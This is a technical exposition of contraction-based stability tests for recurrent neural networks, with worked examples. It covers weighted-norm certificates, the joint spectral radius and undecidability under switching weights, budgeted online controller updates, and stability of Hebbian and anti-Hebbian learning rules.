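The plain norm condition is sound but rejects many networks that settle. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, derive less wasteful tests. The simplest measures the length of a vector as √(q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + …), with a positive weight qᵢ for each unit. Let Q be the diagonal matrix of these weights. The network contracts in this weighted length if the matrix

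WᵀQW − Q

is negative definite, which means that eᵀ(WᵀQW − Q)e is below zero for every nonzero vector e.

To see why, let e be the difference between two states. Multiplying by W turns e into We, and the activation function then multiplies each entry of We by some slope. If all slopes lie between −1 and 1, no entry grows in size, so the weighted length does not grow either. The squared length after the step is therefore at most eᵀWᵀQWe, which is less than eᵀQe, the squared length before the step.

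The matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] passes this test, although its spectral norm is about 10. With q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 200,

WᵀQW − Q = [[−0.75, 5], [5, −50]].

A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is negative definite if its top-left entry is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the entry is −0.75 and the determinant is 37.5 − 25 = 12.5, so the matrix is negative definite and a ReLU network with these weights settles from every starting state. The weighted length of the state shrinks at every step, but its ordinary length may grow by a factor of at most √200, or about 14, before the network settles. A claim of contraction is therefore incomplete without the norm in which it holds.

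For the ReLU counterexample, no choice of Q makes WᵀQW − Q negative definite. The top-left entry is 4q₁ + q₂ − q₁ = 3q₁ + q₂, which is positive, and a negative definite matrix has only negative entries on its diagonal.

Q has to be diagonal because an activation function acts on each unit separately. With a diagonal weighting, setting an entry to zero can never lengthen a vector, but with a non-diagonal weighting it can. For any W with spectral radius below 1, some positive definite matrix P, not necessarily diagonal, makes WᵀPW − P negative definite. In the counterexample, P = [[6, 10], [10, 21]] works. Measured by xᵀPx, the squared length of (1, 0) is 6, and multiplying by W gives (2, −1), whose squared length is 5. The ReLU then turns (2, −1) into (2, 0), whose squared length is 24.

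The test with Q alone allows slopes between −1 and 1, although ReLU, tanh and most other common activation functions never slope downwards. Gokhale and colleagues use this extra fact to certify more networks. If δᵢ is the change in a unit's output and zᵢ the change in its weighted sum, a slope between 0 and 1 implies δᵢ(zᵢ − δᵢ) ≥ 0. Their certificate consists of a positive definite matrix P, a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries and a factor ρ below 1 such that

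δᵀPδ − ρ²eᵀPe + 2δᵀQ(We − δ) ≤ 0 for all vectors e and δ.

For any change the network can produce, the term with Q is zero or positive, so the first two terms add up to at most zero. Each step therefore multiplies the length √(eᵀPe) by at most ρ.

The counterexample also fails this condition. The first step of the doubling sequence gives e = (1, 0) and δ = (2, 0). Then We = (2, −1) and the term with Q vanishes, leaving (4 − ρ²)p₁₁, where p₁₁ is the top-left entry of P. This is positive for every permitted P and ρ.

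Gokhale and colleagues prove that every matrix that passes the test for slopes from −1 to 1 also passes the one for slopes from 0 to 1. Both tests are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software solves in time polynomial in the number of units n. Checking every combination of extreme slopes would take 2ⁿ inequalities. A recipient who gets P, Q and ρ along with the weights only has to confirm that one matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

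They also prove that a certificate for a network that runs in discrete steps carries over to the corresponding continuous network, dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx + u). The converse is false, as a single ReLU unit with weight −3 and input 4 shows. In continuous time the unit settles at 1 from every start, but in discrete steps, where x becomes ReLU(4 − 3x), a unit that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 4 forever. A certificate for a continuous network therefore does not cover a program that runs the network's equations in large steps.

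### Eigenvalue arguments in published proofs

Some published stability proofs have made the same mistake of relying on eigenvalues. Kozachkov and colleagues name two examples, by Haber and Ruthotto (2017) and by Bo Chang and colleagues (2019). Both papers claim that a continuous-time nonlinear system is stable if the eigenvalues of its Jacobian always have real parts below some negative number. This condition is the continuous-time counterpart of a spectral radius below 1.

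The claim is false in general. In the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + e²ᵗx₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂,

both eigenvalues are −1 at every moment. Starting from (0, 1), x₂ decays as e⁻ᵗ, but its growing influence on x₁ makes x₁ increase roughly as eᵗ/2.

Bo Chang and his co-authors' 2019 network behaved stably in practice, although its stability proof is flawed. They kept the symmetric part of the weight matrix, ½(W + Wᵀ), close to zero and slightly negative. Matsuoka had proved in 1992 that, for constant input and activation slopes between 0 and 1, a continuous network has a unique fixed point and always reaches it if the eigenvalues of the symmetric part are below 1. This result does not establish contraction, however. Kozachkov and colleagues give the counterexample W = [[0, −c], [c, 0]] with c of at least 2, which meets Matsuoka's condition but does not contract in any fixed weighted length. Whether it contracts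 in a length that varies with the state is an open question. In their table of competing networks, Kozachkov and colleagues put a question mark rather than a tick beside the 2019 network's claim to stability.

They also prove that an eigenvalue test is sound for continuous networks in several cases, including when the weights are symmetric. Another case uses |W|, the matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. If the eigenvalues of |W| have real parts below 1, a continuous ReLU network with weights W contracts. The original test failed because positive and negative signals cancelled in the linear calculation but not in the network, and this cannot happen with a matrix that has no negative entries. For the ReLU counterexample, |W| has an eigenvalue of 4, so the network fails this test.

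The same confusion between spectral radius and norm appears in a more abstract work, Shih-Yu Chang's *A Universal Theory of Spectral Propagation for Compositional Operator Networks* (2026). It defines a feedback cycle as contractive if either the spectral radius or an operator norm of its operator is below 1. The proof that follows bounds the distance between two outputs by the chosen quantity times the distance between the inputs, then applies Banach's theorem. This bound holds for an operator norm but not, in general, for the spectral radius. A later theorem on chains of layers multiplies one constant per layer, and these constants must also be norms.

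Layers provide an even simpler counterexample than activation functions. The matrices [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] both have spectral radius 0, but applying the second and then the first turns (1, 0) into (4, 0). Spectral radii below 0.9 in every layer therefore do not imply contraction, even for a linear network, whereas spectral norms below 0.9 in every layer do, provided that the activation functions have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Chang's two arguments hold if the spectral norm is used throughout, but a user who checks the spectral radius, as the definition permits, has no guarantee.

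### How much the sound tests reject

A sound test can reject stable networks, as the counterexample shows if we multiply its weights by a number c. The ReLU network with weights c × [[2, 4], [−1, −2]] contracts whenever 0 ≤ c < 0.5. At c = 0.5 the state (1, 0) stays fixed, and above 0.5 it grows.

| Test | Values of c it accepts |
|---|---|
| Spectral radius below 1 | all, including those where the state grows |
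| Spectral norm below 1 | below 0.2 |
| Diagonal Q, slopes from −1 to 1 | below 0.25 |
| P and Q, slopes from 0 to 1 | below 0.5 |

At c = 0.3, the norm is 1.5 and no diagonal Q works alone. The test with both P and Q succeeds with P = [[1, 1], [1, 4]], Q = diag(1, 4) and ρ = 0.8, which can be checked by hand.

The ReLU network settles, but the test with Q alone cannot certify it, because the test has to hold for all activation functions with slopes from −1 to 1. Some networks in this wider class do not settle. If the first unit's output passes through unchanged and the second's changes sign, the state (2, 1) grows by 20% at each step.

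The norm test is often inconclusive for trained networks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, trained a neural network to predict how much a person gains when others in a social network receive a treatment. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the neighbours' values, with weights that add up to less than 1, and multiplies the result by a matrix. The layer's bound is the sum of the weights times the matrix's norm.

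None of 25 trained networks passed. The neighbours' weights added up to about 0.51 in every layer, but the matrix norms rose from 1.96 in the first layer to 3.15 in the last. The largest bound in each network lay between 1.61 and 1.90, with a mean of 1.74. In a smaller run, none of 15 networks passed, and their largest bounds averaged 1.50. These figures are too favourable, because they leave out the path by which each person's own values reach the next layer.

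None of this shows that the 25 networks are unstable. Each one passes its input through four layers and stops, so it has no loop that could diverge, and its predictions do not depend on any fixed point. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari report the failed test only to separate two conditions that older models impose together. Even if such a layer ran in a loop, a bound of 1.74 would mean only that a difference could grow by up to 74% in one step. The bound assumes that the difference points in the direction the matrix stretches most and that every activation function has its steepest slope there. Showing instability requires a specific example, such as the doubling sequence from (1, 0).

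Developers can avoid failed tests by writing the weights in a form that always passes. Bullo and colleagues describe formulas that turn any list of numbers into a contracting network, so ordinary training can adjust the numbers without losing contraction. Gokhale and colleagues derive such a formula for their less conservative certificate and report competitive accuracy on two standard image datasets.

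The effect of requiring contraction on accuracy varies. Kozachkov and colleagues built networks from contracting subnetworks, joined by connections that preserve contraction, and trained them to recognise small colour photographs fed in one pixel at a time. When the subnetworks met the condition on absolute values, the best accuracy was 65.7%, a record for networks with a stability guarantee. With the weighted norm condition, accuracy stayed below 55% in early experiments. S4, a network without such a guarantee, reached 91.1%, but it had 7.9 million parameters and theirs had 130,000, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. The constraint can also improve accuracy. On a task with handwritten digits, removing it from the connections between subnetworks reduced accuracy from 96.7% to 47.0%.

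Some networks fail every contraction test because they can store information. The tanh network above has two resting states, so by Banach's theorem it cannot be a contraction in any norm. Those two states let it store one bit for as long as its input stays the same. A contracting network could not do this because, by definition, the effect of its starting state fades.

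## Why a certificate for each version does not cover a sequence of edits

A contraction certificate applies to one set of weights, in one norm. If a network changes while it is running, its state can grow without limit even when every version has a valid certificate, because the certificates may use different norms.

### Two versions that settle and a sequence that grows

The two matrices with spectral radius 0 from the example of layers can also be two versions of one linear network, with two units and no constant input:

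A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

In version A, the second unit sends twice its value to the first, and in version B, the first unit sends twice its value to the second. Neither version contains a closed loop, so every state reaches zero within two steps.

Suppose an edit swaps the versions after every step. Starting from (1, 0), B gives (0, 2), A gives (4, 0), B gives (0, 8) and A gives (16, 0). The state quadruples every two steps because the edits create a loop that neither version has alone. B's connection carries the signal from the first unit to the second, and A's carries it back. Adding a ReLU changes nothing, since none of these values is negative.

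Each version contracts in its own norm. For A, the norm is √(x₁² + 16x₂²). One step of A turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0), which has norm 2|x₂|. The norm before the step was at least 4|x₂|, so A at least halves the norm. The same argument works for B with the norm √(16x₁² + x₂²).

But no single norm works for both A and B. If both shrank all lengths in the same norm, then B followed by A would shrink them too. Yet those two steps turn (1, 0) into (4, 0), which is four times as long in every norm.

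The edit therefore changes the norm used to measure length. The state (1, 0) has length 1 in A's norm and length 4 in B's. Each step halves the length, but each edit can multiply it by 4, so the state can double at each step, and it does.

### When the state survives the edit

The problem arises only if state carries over from one version of the network to the next. A network that passes each input through its layers once and keeps nothing afterwards has no state to carry over. A network with a loop is also safe if it restarts for each calculation, because each calculation then uses only one version, and that version settles from any starting state. The networks at risk are those that keep a memory of past inputs through an edit and those that control machines, since a software update does not reset a robot's position and speed.

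If the edits stop, the state settles under the last version, starting from wherever the earlier versions left it. The danger in a finite sequence of edits is a large transient, which can break a machine. With A and B, ten edits can enlarge the state by a factor of 2,048 before it drops to zero.

### One norm for every version

This kind of growth cannot occur if there is a single norm and a single factor L below 1 for which every version, at each step, multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. After n steps, two copies of the network that receive the same inputs and the same edits are then at most Lⁿ times as far apart as they were at the start, whatever the order, number and timing of the edits. *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (2011) proves the corresponding result for nonlinear systems in continuous time.

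The condition also covers versions not yet designed, if each passes the test before it goes into service. For a ReLU or tanh network, the operator can fix a diagonal matrix Q of unit weights and a factor L at the start. A checker then accepts a new weight matrix W only if WᵀQW − L²Q has no positive eigenvalue.

All versions need to share a contraction factor below 1 as well as the norm. Suppose successive versions, each in use for one step, multiply distances between states by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Every factor is below 1, but their product never falls below 1/2, so the effect of the starting state never disappears.

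Even with a common norm, the state need not converge, because each edit can move the fixed point. If there is at most one edit per step and each moves the fixed point by at most m, the state's distance from the current fixed point eventually falls to about Lm/(1 − L) or less, where L is the contraction factor per step. This bound is m when L = 0.5 and 9m when L = 0.9. For parameters that drift at a limited speed in continuous time, Bullo and colleagues show that the eventual error is at most ℓ/c² times that speed, where c is the contraction rate and ℓ measures how strongly the parameters affect the dynamics. Doubling c cuts this bound to a quarter.

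### The joint spectral radius

For linear networks, the joint spectral radius determines whether every sequence of versions settles. Rota and Strang introduced it in 1960, according to *Polynomial Norms* (2017). Let Σ be a finite set of square matrices, and let mₜ be the largest norm of any product of t matrices from Σ, in any order and with repetition allowed. The joint spectral radius ρ(Σ) is the limit of the t-th root of mₜ as t grows, and it does not depend on the choice of norm. Every state goes to zero under every sequence exactly when ρ(Σ) is below 1. For A and B, the largest growth over t steps is 2ᵗ, so the joint spectral radius is 2, even though each matrix has spectral radius 0.

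If ρ(Σ) is below 1, a common norm exists. For any number r between ρ(Σ) and 1, we can define the length of a state as the largest value of ‖state after t steps‖ / rᵗ over all t and all sequences. Every matrix in Σ multiplies this length by at most r. For linear networks, the common-norm condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

This equivalence fails for networks with an activation function. The ReLU network whose state doubles has a weight matrix with spectral radius 0, so its joint spectral radius is also 0, because the two are equal for a single matrix. For such networks, the common norm must also be one whose value the activation function cannot increase, such as a norm with diagonal weights.

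For each product length t, the joint spectral radius lies between two computable bounds. The lower bound is the t-th root of the largest spectral radius among the products of t matrices, and the upper bound is the t-th root of the largest norm among those products. For A and B, the bounds are 0 and 2 at t = 1, and both are 2 at t = 2. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, point out that longer products give the radius to any desired accuracy. But two matrices have 2ᵗ products of length t, and no algorithm can approximate the radius in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

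### What no algorithm can decide

Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of square matrices with rational entries, whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1. They proved the same about whether all products of matrices from the set stay bounded. Both results hold even for sets of two matrices.

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata. Such a machine reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some word brings it to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold λ.

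Each letter of the automaton's alphabet has a matrix of transition probabilities. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix, which takes the probability on the accepting states, divides it by the threshold λ and puts it back at the start. If λ = 0.5 and the automaton accepts a word with probability 0.6, applying that word and then the extra matrix multiplies the total by 1.2. Repeating this sequence makes the product grow without limit, so the joint spectral radius is above 1. If the automaton accepts no word with probability above λ, no such sequence multiplies the total by more than 1, and all products stay bounded. An algorithm that decides whether all products stay bounded would therefore also decide whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. A standard construction then combines all the matrices into two larger ones.

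None of these matrices has a negative entry, so a state that starts without negative values never gains any, and a ReLU would leave it unchanged. The difficulty therefore extends to ReLU networks that switch between two versions. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) shows that the result on the joint spectral radius holds even when every entry in both matrices is positive.

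The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis leave open whether an algorithm can decide if the radius is below 1, the property that guarantees settling. If the radius is below 1, a certificate exists, because for some t every product of t matrices has norm below 1, and anyone can check those products. If the radius is above 1, some product has a spectral radius above 1, and a search will find it. Both searches can run forever only if the radius is exactly 1. Given enough time, a sound checker can therefore certify every set of matrices that settles, but no sound checker can have a certificate for every set with a radius of at most 1. If one did, searching for certificates and for growing products at the same time would decide whether the radius is at most 1, which the theorem rules out.

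Even testing every repeating schedule of edits can miss an instability. In *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov prove that there are two 2 × 2 matrices for which applying them in any repeating pattern brings the state to zero, but applying them in some sequence that never repeats does not.

Limiting the number of edits only partly helps. Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo (2010), in *On the Joint Spectral Radius for Bounded Matrix Languages*, consider linear systems in which the number of switches is capped in advance. An algorithm can then decide whether all starting states converge to zero, but not whether they all stay bounded.

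### Waiting between edits

Versions without a common norm can still be safe if the edits are far enough apart. Suppose that A and B each run for n steps before the next edit. Each version shrinks the state by a factor of 0.5ⁿ in its own norm, and the change of norm multiplies the length by at most 4. The state therefore shrinks from one edit to the next if 4 × 0.5ⁿ is below 1, which holds when n is at least 3. Two steps are already enough, because either version reduces every state to zero in two steps. The norms can prove this too if the weight 16 is replaced by 64 in both. Each step then shrinks the length by a factor of 0.25 and the change of norm multiplies it by at most 8, so the length is multiplied by at most 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 from one edit to the next.

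*Using Seminorms To Analyze Contraction of Switched Systems With Only Non-Contracting Modes* (Baum, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a condition for continuous time. A contracting version must run for longer than ln β / (2η) on average, where η is its rate of contraction in its own norm and β is the largest factor by which a change of norm can increase the squared length. Since the condition applies to the average, two edits may come close together if others are further apart.

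Their main result concerns sequences that settle even though no version settles alone. In a simple example with discrete steps, one version multiplies the two units by 0.5 and 1.5, and the other multiplies them by 1.5 and 0.5. Either version alone makes one unit grow forever, but alternating them multiplies both units by 0.75 every two steps. A certificate for each version is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for the sequence to be stable. Relying on this effect would be unwise, though, because the state starts to grow if the next edit is late.

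### Adding and removing units

A structural edit can change the number of entries in the state, so the old and new states no longer fit the same norm. Xue, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Multi-Dimensional Switched Systems with an Application to Open Multi-Agent Systems*, write such an edit as

x_new = Ξx_old + Φ.

Ξ is an identity matrix with rows deleted for the units that disappear and rows of zeros inserted for the new ones. Φ gives the starting values of the new units and any jump in the old ones.

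A diagonal norm extends easily to networks that gain or lose units if each unit keeps the same weight for as long as it exists. Removing a unit cannot increase the norm of the state. Adding a unit with weight q and starting value v increases it by at most √q|v|, which is 0 if the unit starts at 0. Each new version must still contract in the extended norm with the common factor.

One could instead pad the smaller versions with dummy units until all versions have the same size. As Xue and colleagues point out, padding fails if nobody knows the largest size in advance, as with a network that may keep growing. Cutting every version down to the same size would lose information.

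They also show that the state can still converge to zero if the jumps shrink along with it. If the jumps do not shrink, the state can only be shown to stay within some range. For instance, if each step halves the state's length and each edit then adds up to 1, an edit at every step can hold the length at 2 indefinitely.

### Joining contracting subnetworks

Some structural edits join whole subnetworks that already have certificates. Kozachkov and colleagues give rules under which the combined network keeps contracting. They work in continuous time and assume that each subnetwork contracts in a fixed norm.

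Connecting two contracting subnetworks in series, so that the first feeds the second and gets nothing back, produces a contracting network if the first's influence on the second has a bounded slope. Repeating this rule gives contracting chains of any length. But the norm in which a chain contracts depends on the direction and strength of the connection. A and B are examples in discrete steps. Each is a series connection whose norm gives the larger weight to the sending unit. An edit that reverses the connection also reverses the weights, so the series rule certifies each version but not the sequence of edits.

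A feedback connection needs more care. Consider two single units, each of which decays to zero by itself, joined as

dx/dt = −x + by and dy/dt = −y − bx.

The squared length x² + y² changes at the rate −2(x² + y²) + 2bxy − 2bxy. The last two terms cancel, so the pair contracts as fast as the separate units for any b. If both connections instead had the weight +2, a state starting at (1, 1) would grow as eᵗ.

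The general rule produces the same cancellation for subnetworks of any size. Let Mᵢ be the matrix that defines the norm of subnetwork i, and let Lᵢⱼ be the matrix of connections from subnetwork j to subnetwork i. Kozachkov and colleagues set

Lᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ − Mᵢ⁻¹BⱼᵢᵀMⱼ,

where training can choose the matrices B freely. The combined network then contracts at least as fast as its slowest subnetwork.

The norm of the combined network is built from the subnetworks' own norms and does not depend on B. Every choice of B therefore shares the same norm and rate, which satisfies the common-norm condition. The network would keep contracting however often its feedback connections were retrained while it ran. Kozachkov and colleagues did not try this, but in their most accurate networks they trained the connections between subnetworks and kept the weights inside each subnetwork fixed. Changing those weights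 would still require a check that the subnetwork contracts in its old norm.

The feedback rule does not carry over to discrete steps. If two units halve their values at each step and exchange signals with weights b and −b, each step multiplies the length of the vector of their values by √(0.25 + b²), which exceeds 1 when b is above about 0.87.

Weak coupling can also keep a feedback loop stable, whatever the signs of the connections. Bullo and colleagues treat a continuous system with contraction rate c that exchanges signals with a program whose update shrinks distances by a factor L. If c(1 − L) is larger than the product of the two coupling strengths, the pair is stable for any interval between the program's updates. With c = 1 and L = 0.5, this condition holds when the product is below 0.5.

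### Updating a controller while the machine runs

One can check how large the state is at the moment of the edit, instead of requiring a common norm or a fixed wait. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) does this for neural networks that control machines.

The machine, which control engineers call the plant, has a state x, a control input u and a disturbance w:

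x_t = f(x_{t−1}, u_{t−1}) + w_t.

The starting state counts as the first disturbance. The controller is a recurrent neural network that contains a model of the plant. It recovers w by subtracting the model's predicted state from the measured state, then computes u from w.

Saccani and colleagues measure a whole signal by one number ‖·‖, such as the square root of the sum of its squares over all time. The plant has gain γ_F if ‖x‖ ≤ γ_F(‖u‖ + ‖w‖), and the controller has gain γ_M if ‖u‖ ≤ γ_M‖w‖. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

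‖x‖ ≤ γ_F(γ_M + 1)‖w‖.

A disturbance of finite size therefore produces a state signal of finite size. This property is weaker than contraction because it does not require different trajectories to approach each other.

When an update replaces the controller during operation, the new controller starts with an empty memory and receives the plant's current state as its first input, which acts like a new disturbance. That state can add as much as γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| to the size of the signal before the next update, where |x| is the norm of the state at the time of replacement. Over infinitely many updates, these additions can sum to infinity, even though each controller is stable by itself.

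The remedy is to give update number i a budget rᵢ and to allow the update only if

γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| ≤ rᵢ.

Saccani and colleagues prove that the state and the control input then have finite size for every disturbance of finite size, however many updates there are, provided that the controllers' gains all stay below a common limit and the budgets are summable. If signals are measured by their squares, "summable" means that the squares of the budgets have a finite sum.

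For example, let the plant gain be 2, the controller gain 3 and the budget 0.8. The condition becomes 2 × (3 + 1) × |x| ≤ 0.8, so the update may go ahead only when the norm of the state is at most 0.1.

A designer can apply the rule in two ways. In the scheduled scheme, the controller attempts an update at fixed intervals, measures the state and computes the largest gain the new network may have, rᵢ/(γ_F|x|) − 1. With the same plant and budget, a state of norm 0.05 allows a gain of up to 7, and a state of norm 0.2 allows a gain of up to 1. At a norm of 0.4 or more, no positive gain is allowed, so the old controller stays. In the state-triggered scheme, the designer fixes the largest permitted gain in advance, and the system waits until the state is small enough before updating.

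Neither scheme needs a minimum time between updates. Stability depends only on the new controller's gain, so the controller does not have to be the best one available, and training can stop whenever time runs out.

### What happens as the budget shrinks

When size means the sum of squares, an endless series of budgets must tend to zero, and the limit on the state at which an update is permitted shrinks in proportion. If the budget starts at 0.8 and halves with each update, the limits in the example are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the eleventh update requires a state no larger than about 0.0001. Lowering the controller's gain from 3 to almost 0 helps only a little, because it raises the limit by a factor of less than 4. The theorem guarantees stability under any number of updates, but updates may become rare or stop altogether, which leaves the last controller in service.

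Saccani and colleagues suggest choosing the budgets from a simulated run, so that they are large early on, when the state is expected to be large, and then fade. Another option is to measure a signal by its largest value instead of its sum of squares. The budgets then only have to stay bounded, so a constant budget of 0.8 is allowed and updates can continue under a permanent disturbance. But the guarantee is weaker, because the state need not approach zero. After the first update, with the same gains, the state stays below 0.8 plus 8 times the largest disturbance. This option also requires gain bounds for the new measure, whereas the experiments used bounds for sums of squares.

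### Two simulated tests

Both experiments used the scheduled scheme and simulated robots as point masses with friction, in steps of 0.05 seconds. In the first, two robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting the obstacles or each other. The system attempted an update every two steps and optimised each new controller over the next 25 steps. The baseline was a controller trained in advance over all 100 steps and then left fixed. Over 50 runs, updating reduced the average loss, which combined distance from the target, control effort and closeness to obstacles, by 35.1%. With two sudden pushes that were absent from the fixed controller's training, the reduction was 40.3%.

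In the second experiment, one robot followed a circular path between two moving obstacles for 300 steps and attempted an update at every step. Over 50 runs, its cost was lower and less variable than with the fixed controller. It also did better than a planner that recomputed a sequence of control inputs at each step.

These results support adapting the controller, but they are weaker evidence that the update condition is needed. Neither experiment tested the same networks updated without the condition, so the results do not show the harm it prevents. Saccani and colleagues report no results for the state-triggered scheme.

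The guarantee also requires that the plant is already stable or that an ordinary controller stabilises it first, as in both experiments. The designer needs an upper bound on the plant's gain, which Saccani and colleagues computed from the least favourable friction. Overestimating the gain only delays updates, but underestimating it can allow an update that breaks the condition. The proof assumes that the controller's model of the plant is exact. Saccani and colleagues leave model errors to future work, so the theorem would not apply as it stands to a real robot, whose friction changes with wear.

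## Stability of weights and activity together, and why it can cause forgetting

Saccani and colleagues' rule relies on choosing when each update happens. A network that learns continuously has no separate updates to time, because its weights and activity are always changing each other. Proofs for several learning rules treat the weights and activity as a single state and show that this combined state contracts. But a contracting system loses all trace of its starting state, which here includes the initial weights, so the network also loses whatever those weights had already learned.

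### The two-block condition

Let x be the activity of the units and w the list of weights. *Learning and stabilization of winner-take-all dynamics through interacting excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* writes the coupled system as

dx/dt = f(x, w) and dw/dt = g(x, w),

where f describes the network and g the learning rule. It derives stability conditions on the parameters of the learning rule instead of on individual weights, so the conditions cover whatever weights the rule produces.

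To test for contraction, we give two copies of the network the same inputs but different starting activity and weights. Let p be the distance between their activities, q the distance between their weights, and p′ and q′ the rates at which these distances change. Suppose that

p′ ≤ −a·p + b·q and q′ ≤ c·p − d·q.

The positive numbers a and d measure how fast differences in activity and in weights, respectively, die out by themselves. The number b measures how strongly a difference in weights disturbs the activity, and c measures how strongly a difference in activity disturbs the learning. Both differences shrink to zero if ad > bc.

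To prove this, we look for a positive number m such that the total p + m·q always decreases. Its rate of change is at most −(a − c·m)p − (d·m − b)q, so m must lie between b/d and a/c. Such an m exists exactly when bc < ad.

For example, let a = 1, d = 0.5 and b = 0.4, so that ad = 0.5. If c = 0.8, then bc = 0.32, which is less than ad, so the pair passes. Any m between 0.8 and 1.25 works, and m = 1 shows that p + q shrinks at a rate of at least 0.1. If c = 1.5, then bc = 0.6, which is greater than ad, and the pair fails because m would have to be both above 0.8 and below 0.67.

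A pair that fails the condition may still be stable, because the condition does not depend on the signs of the coupling terms. For example, the system x′ = −x + 0.4w, w′ = 1.5x − 0.5w grows from almost every starting point. If 1.5x becomes −1.5x, the system settles, although a, b, c and d are the same.

### Hebbian learning with decay

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. It can run away, since stronger connections produce more activity and more activity produces stronger connections. Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2022), in *Modeling and Contractivity of Neural-Synaptic Networks with Hebbian Learning*, add a decay term to the weights and prove when the whole system contracts. Their simplest model is

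xᵢ′ = −c_n xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼφ(xⱼ) + uᵢ and wᵢⱼ′ = hᵢⱼφ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ) − c_s wᵢⱼ + vᵢⱼ.

Here c_n and c_s are the decay rates of activity and weights, φ is the activation function, hᵢⱼ is the strength of learning, and u and v are outside inputs.

The four constants of the two-block condition must hold for every state the network can reach, so the proof starts by bounding the weights. Suppose φ lies between 0 and 1 and its slope is at most 1. If h and v are the largest sizes of hᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ, decay stops any weight from growing beyond (h + v)/c_s. With at most k incoming connections per unit, the constants are a = c_n − k(h + v)/c_s, b = k, c = 2h and d = c_s. The condition ad > bc then becomes

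c_n c_s > k(3h + v).

Centorrino and colleagues try this on six neurons joined by six connections, modelled on part of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. With k = 2, h = 1 and v = 1.5, the right side is 9. They set c_n = 3.6 and c_s = 3.2, so the left side is 11.52 and the network passes the test. With three incoming connections per neuron, the right side would be 13.5 and the network would fail.

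The certified contraction rate is 0.54, while the rate measured in simulations was 4.10. The simulated rate cannot hold for all pairs of states, because without self-connections the contraction rate cannot exceed the average of the twelve variables' individual decay rates, which is 3.4. The true worst-case rate is therefore between 0.54 and 3.4.

### Learning rules whose influences cancel

Centorrino and colleagues need a ceiling on activity, because the influence of activity on Hebbian learning grows with the activity itself. Kozachkov, Lundqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving stable dynamics in neural circuits*, avoid this with a rule whose cross-influences cancel:

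xᵢ′ = h(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + uᵢ(t) and Wᵢⱼ′ = −kᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − γ(t)Wᵢⱼ.

In this model, h is a leak term (such as −xᵢ), kᵢⱼ is a learning rate, and γ is a positive decay rate. Activity is measured relative to each neuron's usual firing rate, so it can be negative. When two neurons are active together, the rule weakens a positive (excitatory) connection between them and strengthens a negative (inhibitory) one, so it is anti-Hebbian for excitation and Hebbian for inhibition.

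A single unit shows the cancellation. Let x′ = −x + wx + u and w′ = −kx² − γw, and let δx and δw be small differences between two copies. If we measure their squared distance as δx² + δw²/(2k), the cross-influences contribute 2x·δx·δw and −2x·δx·δw, which add up to zero however large x is. What remains is

−2(1 − w)δx² − (γ/k)δw²,

which is negative as long as w is below 1. A weight that starts above 1 can make distances grow for a while, but the rule always pushes positive weights down.

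In a larger network the cancellation also requires symmetric weights, meaning that each connection is as strong in one direction as in the other. The rule makes the weights symmetric because it changes both directions equally, and the decay removes any initial difference. Kozachkov and colleagues assume that activity passes between neurons without an activation function, and that the matrix of learning rates is symmetric, with positive entries and no negative eigenvalues. Equal learning rates meet the second condition. They allow any finite input and any ratio between the speeds of learning and activity. In their simulations, the weights did not all decay to zero, so the network did not become stable just by losing its connections.

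The theorem covers only this family of rules. Gradient training on a task generally does not belong to it, because its weight changes depend on errors, not just on which neurons are active together.

For other rules with a decay term, they prove that a network contracts if every neuron satisfies

p(g·w_max + α·r_max) < β.

Here p is the neuron's number of incoming connections, α the share of them that learn, and β the rate at which the neuron would contract in isolation. Across the network, w_max limits the size of a weight, r_max a neuron's output, and g the slope of the activation function. With β = g = r_max = 1 and w_max = 0.05, a neuron may have up to 19 incoming connections if none of them learns, but only 6 if a tenth of them do. Sparse connections help satisfy the condition, though some networks can satisfy it only by having no connections.

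### Neural networks that learned in flight

Aircraft engineers had to deal with this coupling earlier. In adaptive flight control, a neural network changes its weights during flight to compensate for damage or for errors in the controller's model of the aircraft. Stability proofs for these systems usually establish boundedness, which is weaker than contraction. They use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and that never increases over time.

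For a simple case, let e be the tracking error, w a network weight, w* its unknown ideal value and s a measured signal, with

e′ = −e + (w − w*)s and w′ = −k·e·s.

The function V = e² + (w − w*)²/k changes at the rate −2e², because the terms containing s cancel. V never increases, so the error and the weight stay bounded for every signal s. The proof assumes that a constant ideal weight w* exists, but does not show that w ever reaches it.

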